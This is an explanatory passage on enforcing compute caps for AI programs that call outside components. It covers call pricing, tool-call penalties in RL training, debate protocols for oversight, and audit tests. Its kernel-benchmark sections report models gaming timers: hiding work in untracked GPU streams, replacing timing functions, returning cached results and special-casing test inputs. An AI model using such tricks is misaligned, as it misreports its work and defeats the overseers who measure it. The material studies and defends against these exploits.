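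This condition counts the outside component's own work only if the designer includes it in the price. Let b be 1, so that prices are in operations. Suppose the work takes 10⁹ operations inside, while the query takes 10³ and the component uses 10¹² to answer it. If calls are free, offloading cuts the counted operations from a billion to a thousand, while the number actually performed rises a thousandfold. Offloading still lowers the counted total at any price below 999,999,000.

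A slightly higher charge stops this call, even though the charge is only a thousandth of the operations the component uses. But the designer usually has to set one charge for many tasks, without knowing how many operations each would take inside. At a charge of 10¹⁰, a task that takes 10¹¹ operations inside still goes to the component, which uses ten times as many. Only a charge near 10¹², the number the component uses, stops all the wasteful calls and still allows calls that replace even more work.

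A call can also save code. If the program would need another million bits to do the work itself, and the designer would accept 10,000 extra operations to save one bit, the call saves the equivalent of another 10¹⁰ operations. The break-even charge in the example then rises from 10⁹ to 1.1 × 10¹⁰ operations.

Charging for arithmetic by the length of its operands, or charging a reporter for the predictor's upstream computation, brings the charge close to the computation actually used. When nobody outside a company knows how much compute its model uses, the designer can charge the commercial price, as Su and colleagues did when they trained their orchestrator.

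### Full cost, marginal cost or a one-off charge

The amount of computation counted for a shared component depends on whether the count includes building it. For example, a model might take 10²⁴ operations to train and use 10¹² on each call, and a thousand programs might each call it a million times.

| Charge | Cost to one program | What the charge suits |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10²⁴ for training + 10¹⁸ for calls | Judging everything one system relies on |
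| Marginal | 10¹⁸ for calls | Limiting further use of a component that exists anyway |
| One-off | 10¹⁸ for calls, with 10²⁴ added once for the whole group | Comparing one group of programs with another |

A marginal charge leaves out preparation, so it encourages people to do the work beforehand. If a program can't avoid the first call, a full charge does little to discourage more, because the first call adds 10²⁴ operations and the next million together add only a millionth of that.

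A one-off charge gives the right total for the group, but someone has to decide which programs belong to the group. If the designer caps each program separately, there is no group to charge, so it is more informative to report the component's training compute next to the cap and charge each program for its calls.

### Paying for a library once

Library learning applies a one-off charge to code. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that solves programming tasks and builds its own library of functions along the way. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks and are short in the current language. In the sleep phase called abstraction, it looks for pieces that several solutions share and adds the most useful ones to the library. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same principle to descriptions of events, gives the quantity to minimize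 as

L(library) + sum over programs of L(program | library).

If a function takes 200 bits to write down and 10 bits to call, using it once takes 210 bits when it is in the library and 200 when it is written directly into the program. Using it twice takes 220 bits with the library and 400 without, so the function goes into the library only when programs share it.

If the library's bits weren't counted, even a subroutine used once would add 10 bits to the total instead of 200, so every complete solution would go into the library. Ten bits are enough to identify any of 1,000 solutions, so the program for each of 1,000 tasks would shrink to a 10-bit index into a table of answers. The counted programs would total 10,000 bits, however long the solutions were.

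Charging for the library can also lead to functions that are too narrow. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) describes a drawing task where compression may favour a function that draws shapes with sides of length 3 over one that accepts any length. The narrower function saves more bits on the tasks solved so far, but a programmer would probably choose the general one.

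A good library makes programs much easier to find. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) explains that learned functions greatly reduce the depth of the search while slightly increasing its breadth. In a simplified example, there are 10¹² possible 12-step programs built from 10 basic operations. If adding five learned functions shortens the solution to four steps, there are only 15⁴, or 50,625, possible programs of that length. A rule that forbids shared functions gives up this advantage.

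Because the formula leaves out running time, a cap on compute still needs a price for each call.

### Training models to make fewer calls

Developers often train tool-using models with a reward that depends only on the answer, which makes calls free. *ASTRA* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. When the reward was simply the share of sub-tasks solved, the model took more and more turns until training collapsed. Training stayed stable with a reward of about

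2k / (n + c)

for solving k of n sub-tasks with c calls. Solving all four sub-tasks scores 1 with four calls and 0.5 with twelve.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls. In one version of their method, training keeps track of the smallest number of calls, n, that has led to a correct answer to the same question. If n is at least 1, an attempt with m calls gets the factor

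sin(π × m / (m + n)).

The reward for making few calls is 1 when m equals n and 0.71 when m is three times n. It is multiplied by the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls it took. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead, the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

Even a penalty that applies only to correct answers can give a correct answer a negative score. A common training method scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of all attempts at the same question from its own reward, then dividing by the spread of those rewards. If four attempts are all correct, but three use one call and the fourth uses two, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. The fourth then gets a negative score, as a wrong answer normally would. Halving the penalty doesn't change that score, because the spread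 halves too. Fang and Sun (2026) call this sign reversal in *AdaTIR*. They penalize calls only on questions the model often gets right, and limit the penalty's effect according to how strongly correctness distinguishes the attempts.

When some attempts are correct and others wrong, the same method can make a small penalty too weak, because differences in correctness outweigh it, as Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Act Wisely*. They score calls separately, compare those scores only among correct attempts, and give the result its own weight. On a test of reading charts, accuracy was 51.0 per cent with no weight on calls, 54.1 per cent with a weight of 0.15 and 51.5 per cent with 0.20. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds that a strong penalty early in training may make a model stop exploring tools before it has learned when they help.

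The penalty's effect also depends on its reference point. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Wang's method and used it to train a 27-billion-parameter model. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. This didn't happen with smaller models. In Wang's method, the reference point falls whenever the model finds a correct answer with fewer calls, so Ye and colleagues instead fix a budget for each task before training. An extra call uses a third of a three-call budget but a tenth of a ten-call budget.

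The table gives results from three of these studies. The first four rows compare models trained with and without a charge for calls, and the last two compare trained models with untrained ones.

| Study | Model and test | Accuracy | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, factual questions | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, factual questions | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 |
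| Fang and Sun | 7 billion parameters, school mathematics | 91.0% → 92.8% | 0.83 → 0.02 |
| Fang and Sun | 7 billion parameters, competition mathematics (AMC) | 74.7% → 72.3% | 1.44 → 1.02 |
| Ye and colleagues | 27 billion parameters, GAIA | 51.3% → 57.4% | 10.66 → 5.20 |
| Ye and colleagues | 9 billion parameters, GAIA | 40.2% → 39.8% | 8.26 → 3.42 |

Models can evidently drop many calls with little or no loss of accuracy, though the gain in the fifth row may partly come from training in general. Of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model dropped, a judge model classed 58 per cent as repeats, 20 per cent as adding no information and 21 per cent as necessary. The 9-billion-parameter model also became less accurate on four other sets of questions. When the prompt merely stated a budget, the untrained model made slightly more calls and solved fewer tasks.

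Other designs try not to penalize necessary calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives each task an allowance, so a task that needs four calls can use six before the penalty starts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) subtracts 0.5 for each call that a judge model considers unnecessary because a competent model could answer without it. Since this standard depends on what the judge thinks a competent model can do, a small capped model may be penalized for calls it needs.

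Ye and colleagues also penalize missing evidence. They count an attempt that makes no calls as having used its whole budget, even if the answer is correct. This discourages guessing, but it would be the wrong rule for a cap meant to reward a model for doing the work itself.

An agent can make fewer calls without using less computation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned for longer between calls made fewer calls, and more than 70 per cent of those calls succeeded. The objective has a separate term for this reasoning because it also takes compute.

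Most of these penalties also treat all calls alike. A model that passes each question to a much larger model needs only one call per question. Wang's formula gives it the full reward unless it sometimes answers correctly without a call. Penalizing the number of calls therefore does little to prevent a model from offloading whole questions.

### Limiting what passes through a call

The designer can limit the number of queries and the length of each query and answer. For yes-or-no questions, limiting answer length restricts very little, since each answer is already only one bit.

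Limiting the length of queries is more effective in that case. If the questions are 1,000 bits long and queries can have at most 50 bits, the program can't forward a question in one piece and has to compute a shorter query from it. The component must also erase each query before it receives the next, or the program could send the question in 20 parts.

Even a short query can identify a stored answer. Fifty bits are more than enough to give each of 10,000 questions its own fingerprint, so the designer still has to freeze the component before anyone draws the test questions. It should also stay frozen while the capped program trains. Training both together can store the solution in the component and teach the program a short code for requesting it.

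Allowing only certain types of question gives a stronger guarantee, because the designer can calculate the most work a call will do, as with the sorting routine inside a circuit. This rule is much harder to enforce for a general language model, since someone has to decide whether a request to "check this paragraph" is really a request to solve the problem it contains.

Limits on bits alone can leave a program surprisingly powerful if the outside components argue with each other. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a judge who has to find out what a circuit outputs. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other points to a gate where the value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs, which for a circuit with s gates takes at most

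log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For about a million gates, that is 23 bits. Reading them is enough for the judge to get the right answer, as long as one debater is honest and can find the error. This is useful for oversight, but a cap meant to limit what the judge can accomplish would have to allow fewer than 23 bits.

### Debates that count human judgments

In debate schemes for AI oversight, the scarce outside component is usually a person. Two models do most of the reasoning, and the designer counts how often the judge has to ask for a human judgment.

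Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model carries out the plan step by step and explains each decision, such as leaving out a study because of a serious flaw. The other model can object to one step, and people then judge only that step. For a plan with T steps and questions of l bits, the theorem gives these bounds when people always answer the same question in the same way:

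- each honest debater's work: O(T log T)
- the judge's work: O(l log T)
- questions to people: O(1), a constant that doesn't grow with T.

Real judgments vary, so a second theorem treats them as random. K measures how sensitive the final result is to these judgments. If the chance of each judgment changes by at most 1 per cent, the chance of the final result changes by less than K per cent. The number of questions to people is O(K²), which still doesn't grow with T if K is constant, but the method saves nothing once K reaches about √T.

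A constant number of human answers can still be large. The published protocol estimates the disputed judgment from 192 × d² × log 100 samples, where d is about 150 × K. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that comes to about 20 million human answers. The theorem describes how the number of answers grows, and a practical version would need far smaller constants.

This scheme requires a complete argument that people could check in full. Earlier debates avoided this requirement by breaking a claim into smaller claims and examining one at a time, but a dishonest debater can exploit that. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but finding a false one would require factoring the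 number.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the opponent estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw in an argument. A *prover* splits the claim into q smaller claims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one claim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. After d rounds, a person judges one small piece of the argument. If one of the q claims is false and neither model can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false, and the prover can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong.

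The person's share of the work is tiny, but the models' share may not be. For inputs of length n, and a permitted error of η in the average reward, one debate takes

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η²)

calls to models of the prover's kind. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two smaller claims per round and about 10 billion for ten.

An honest prover can count on winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of this condition. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is about one in 4.2 million for ρ = 4 and d = 10 rounds. The permitted error η must be even smaller, so the factor 1/η² alone exceeds 10¹³. To keep false arguments out, the protocol also rejects correct arguments that are too unstable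 to meet the condition.

One model may sometimes be enough instead of two. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study a single model that has to prove its result to a judge. The judge can check a sample of the outside answers if the result stays the same when up to a share ε of them are wrong. One version needs O(1/ε) queries, on the order of 100 when ε is 1 per cent, and is secure against a cheating model with limited computing power. No such method works for every computation, because when a result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all.

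In all these schemes, the judge can be small because other components do the computation. The debate or proof has to supply the information about the answer that the judge's size can't. Capping the judge therefore helps limit human effort, but the designer has to limit the models' compute separately.

### Choosing between a price and a limit

A penalty for each call suits tasks that vary a lot, because the program can make more calls where they help most. The designer needs to know roughly how large the penalty should be, but not how many calls each task requires. A fixed limit needs no penalty, but the designer must know how many calls each task requires, since a limit of five exactly fits a task that needs five and makes a task that needs six impossible.

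If the charge for a call is too high, a program will do the component's work itself even when that takes more computation. For example, if the component uses 10¹² operations and each call is charged as 10¹³, a program will use 5 × 10¹² of its own operations to avoid the call. Fang and Sun's results show that models can take over outside work in this way. With tools disabled, their model scored 4.8 points higher on a mathematics competition than one trained without the charge. This is a good result if the cap is meant to test the model's own ability. If the cap is meant to save compute or make the work easy to inspect, the charge may have defeated that purpose by replacing a short, readable program with a longer calculation inside the model.

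Narrow interfaces have a similar drawback. A program whose calculator accepts only ten-digit numbers can still multiply two twenty-digit numbers, but it needs four calls and extra code to combine the results. If the restriction removes a whole type of question, the program may have to contain its own calculator, which wastes space if the external one wasn't hiding any computation that mattered.

Restricting calls is better than penalizing them when one wrong call could do serious harm. For example, if the component can supply instructions for a weapon, the designer should block that type of question, because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any finite penalty.

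## Testing whether work has moved outside the count

Penalizing or limiting calls works only if the designer can measure what a program uses. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). The reward was the speedup over a reference program on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each involve writing a faster version of some neural-network calculation. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 generated programs did work where the timer missed it, and the reported 18-fold speedup was entirely false.

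### Work in a second queue

A GPU takes its work from queues called *streams*. A program adds a calculation to a stream and carries on without waiting for the result. To time a program, KernelBench added a start marker to the main stream, ran the program, and added an end marker to the same stream. The GPU recorded the time when it reached each marker. If the program had sent its calculation to a second stream, there was almost nothing between the markers, so the GPU reached the end marker nearly at once.

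The answer could still pass the correctness check, because the GPU does finish the calculation, but after the end marker. Suppose the calculation takes 9 milliseconds and sending it to another stream takes 0.5. The timer then records 0.5 milliseconds, an apparent 18-fold speedup over a reference program that takes 9, even though the user waits as long as before.

Li and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt would not be enough to stop programs from running work on streams the timer missed. They changed the timer so that the main stream waits for all the program's other streams before the GPU reaches the end marker. This covers only streams the benchmark knows about. Work in a background thread or a separate process needs another check.

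The model also learned to store results under the memory address of the input. When a new input appeared at an old address, the program returned the old answer. This should have failed the correctness check, but the check tolerates small differences, and some wrong answers were close enough to pass. Other programs made the task itself smaller, for instance by processing fewer inputs at once. Shrinking the task skips work, while using a second stream or a stored result moves it outside the timed period, but all three look the same on the timer.

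### Borrowed code and leftover answers

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's creators, lists further tricks. Some programs call an existing library instead of containing a *kernel*, the low-level GPU code that the task asks for. Some contain a kernel but never run it. Others do nothing, and pass because the benchmark reads their answer from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer.

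The timer counts the time a library call takes, so someone who only wants fast software has no reason to object to the call. The call matters if the benchmark is supposed to show that the model can write kernels.

Finding a kernel in the code doesn't show that the kernel does the calculation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs in which the library does the whole calculation and a kernel only copies the result. Other programs run a real kernel but ignore its output.

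### How often the tricks still appear

Training environments now check for many of these tricks. KernelGYM, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dr. Kernel*, records which kernels run. It tests each program in both training and evaluation modes, because some programs had skipped the real calculation in one of them. A program that runs no kernel of its own counts as incorrect. With this check in place, the share of programs with such tricks fell from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent during training.

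A kernel that only copies the library's result would pass this check, because it does run. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels and add it to the reward. That share was 0.014 per cent in one program and 86 per cent in a better one. An auditor of a cap would want a similar measure, although a needlessly slow kernel also takes up a large share.

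In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5 per cent of the total. The four most common tricks are listed below.

| Trick | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 259 | Stricter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | Checking that the functions are the same before and after the run |
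| Using a stream the timer misses | 100 | A ban on extra streams |
| Returning stored results | 67 | New inputs at new memory addresses |

The defences also restrict legitimate programs, since a ban on extra streams rules out those that use them to do several things at once. *CANN Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark for Ascend chips, restricts such programs instead of ranking them fully. In training, *StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a flagged program no reward, however fast it is. This depends on accurate flagging, and the model that checked code for CUDA-L1 recognized tricks a little over 60 per cent of the time.

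Changing the test inputs can expose programs that skip work the standard inputs don't require. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's standard inputs contained no negative numbers, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognized the shape of the test input and returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added larger, smaller and negative inputs, and compared the programs with a version of the reference that uses a standard setting for faster matrix multiplication. Together, the two changes cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than the reference. Most of that drop came from the fairer reference, so a false gain doesn't always mean that a program has hidden work.

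After both changes, 453 programs still beat the reference. Two language models read their code, and both flagged six of them. Zhang and colleagues judged two of the six to be legitimate and four, or 0.9 per cent of the 453, to be real exploits. One of the four multiplies a long row of numbers and stops once the computer can't distinguish the product from zero. That happened early with every input in the new tests, so the tests couldn't catch the exploit. When the researchers left the test inputs out of the task description, the models that wrote the programs got all four tasks right. One of the two models that read the code also flagged 34 programs that the other accepted, and the other flagged 8 that the first accepted, so an auditor who relies on a single model has many disputed cases to check by hand.

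### Measuring from outside

An auditor of any cap can begin by measuring total resource use from outside the capped program. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each generated kernel in the software that runs a complete language model. A separate program then measures the time between sending a request and receiving the reply. Work in another stream, thread or process either delays the reply or finishes too late and makes the answer wrong. On average, the models tested passed all the ordinary correctness tests on 43 per cent of tasks, but met the accuracy and speed requirements in the full system on only 19 per cent.

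Clock time is a poor measure of total computation, because a thousand processors in another building can answer within a second. An auditor checking a compute cap therefore also needs the provider's bill, the power use or the network traffic. Even these leave out work done before measurement began, such as filling a database with answers.

Reported times can be checked against the hardware's physical limits. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter reported time means the program skipped work or did work that the timer didn't record.

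A program can also beat such a limit honestly by finding a shorter method. In one CUDA-L1 task, which multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, the generated program skips the zeros and runs 64 times as fast. The largest speedup, 120-fold, comes from a program that checks whether one setting is zero and, if so, skips the entire calculation, according to DeepReinforce's summary of its own work, *CUDA-L1* (2025). That shortcut may well be correct, but it is weak evidence of how well the model writes GPU code. Zhang and colleagues removed three KernelBench tasks because the correct output is zero for every input.

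### Removing or replacing the call

The next test is to replace the exempt component with a stand-in that accepts the same queries and returns an empty reply in the usual format. Without a stand-in, the program may crash. If the score stays the same, the program probably didn't need the component for these questions. But it may have a second source of the same help, so the auditor should also try removing several components together.

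If the score drops when the component is removed, the program depends on it, but the component may not have done work that the cap was meant to limit. A program that can no longer open its input files will fail every question, even if it did all the reasoning itself. A model that always had a calculator during training had no reason to learn long multiplication, so the auditor should train a second version without the component. Its score is better evidence of what a program within the cap can do by itself, though more training might raise it.

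The auditor can also shuffle the replies instead of removing them, so that each question gets the reply to a different question. This keeps the format but removes the useful content, like a control task for a probe. If the score doesn't change, the program isn't using the content. If the program does worse with shuffled replies than with empty ones, it relies on the replies without checking them.

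Swapping in a weaker component of the same kind can show how much the program relies on the original component's ability. If an 8-billion-parameter model replaces one with 400 billion and the score hardly changes, the program was probably using the larger model for something easy. A large drop is harder to interpret, because it could also come from the new component writing its replies differently. The Orchestrator's lower score with an unfamiliar set of models is hard to interpret for the same reason.

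### The same model in two setups

Some published scores amount to a removal test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software around the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness sets which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests.

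ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard one carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, an adapter for a provider's own system, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
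| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Faisal (2026) reports the perfect score with the adapter in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's standard score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The last row comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents built the second harness itself and may have tested on different games than ARC Prize did, so that comparison is weaker.

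The adapter adds 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra without changing either model. The GPT-6 run cost $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain. The adapter mostly returns the model's own earlier reasoning, which the standard harness discards, and doesn't appear to supply answers from elsewhere. This is probably harmless if the cap is on parameters, but the stored reasoning should count toward a cap on working memory. ARC Prize calls this reasoning "opaque", so an inspector may be unable to read what passes from one request to the next.

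The companies and ARC Prize disagree about which score is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness of the time, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score is more useful to a customer who will use the model with the adapter, but comparing models with equal outside help requires the standard score.

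In Su and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 11.7 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam with web search and a code interpreter than without them. The gain could come from retrieved facts, from calculations or from test answers posted online. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to remove one tool at a time and block pages that contain the questions.

### Narrowing the call and varying its strength

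An auditor can also limit how much information passes through the call. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the score holds up when each reply is a single bit, the program needs only a verdict from the component. If the score falls as soon as queries must be shorter than the questions, the program may have been forwarding the questions whole. The score may also fall because the limit cuts queries off mid-sentence, which is less likely if the program has time to adapt to the limit before the test.

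The last test varies how often the component is right. Suppose a program follows the component's answer on a share f of the questions, and answers the rest itself with accuracy a. If the component is right with probability s on any question, then

score = f × s + (1 − f) × a.

The score is a linear function of s with slope f. The slope is 1 for the forwarding program and 0 for a program that ignores the component. For yes-or-no questions, the auditor can lower s by reversing a random share of the component's answers, which leaves their format unchanged.

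A program can depend on the component and still produce a flat line. Suppose the program must factor large numbers and checks each proposed answer by multiplying. If it may ask the component ten times and each reply has an independent 50 per cent chance of being right, it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. A more accurate component would hardly raise the score, even though the component finds every factor. Removing the component would reveal this dependence, so the auditor shouldn't rely on the plot alone.

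### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A customs office uses a model with one billion parameters to decide whether a declaration is suspicious. Inspectors have studied this model closely, and the cap on size is meant to ensure that this model makes the decisions. It may also call a model with 400 billion parameters to translate declarations, and the larger model doesn't count toward the cap. The test set has 1,000 declarations in English, which the small model can read, and 1,000 in languages it can't. Half of each group are suspicious, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The system scores 94 per cent on both groups.

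The auditor first compares the large model's bill with the log of calls. The two match, so hidden calls to it are unlikely. For each declaration, the small model processes about 1,000 tokens and the large one about 500. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the small model uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP and the large one 4 × 10¹⁴, so the large model does 99.5 per cent of the computation. Translation alone could explain this share, but the log also shows calls for declarations already in English, and many replies include an opinion on whether the declaration looks suspicious.

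The auditor then changes what the calls return.

| What the calls return | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| The large model's full reply | 94% | 94% |
| The original text, unchanged | 71% | 51% |
| A translation from an ordinary translation program | 71% | 70% |
| The same, after retraining the small model | 80% | 79% |
| Only the large model's verdict, as one word | 93% | 94% |

With 1,000 declarations in each group, chance can shift these scores by up to about 3 points. The fall to 51 per cent is not concerning, because the small model can't read those declarations without a translation, and the office allowed translation. The fall from 94 to 71 per cent in English is more concerning. Part of it arose because the small model had learned to rely on the large model's output, and retraining recovers 9 of the 23 points.

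The last row is the clearest evidence, because a single word from the large model restores the original score, even for declarations in languages the small model can't read.

Finally, the auditor asks the large model for a verdict on every declaration and finds that 96 per cent of its verdicts are right. Reversing some of them at random, while leaving the translations intact, lowers this to 86 and then 76 per cent. The system's score falls from 94 to 85.5 and then 77 per cent. The slope is

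(94 − 77) / (96 − 76) = 0.85,

so the system follows the large model's verdict on about 85 per cent of declarations. The log shows only one call per declaration, which rules out repeated attempts.

The auditor concludes that the system meets the cap as written but fails its purpose, because the large model makes most of the decisions. The office can switch to the translation program and accept a score of about 80 per cent, or keep the original system, which scores 94 per cent, and have its inspectors study the large model too. The original system would have passed if the office had set the cap only to make the small model fit on an officer's handheld scanner.
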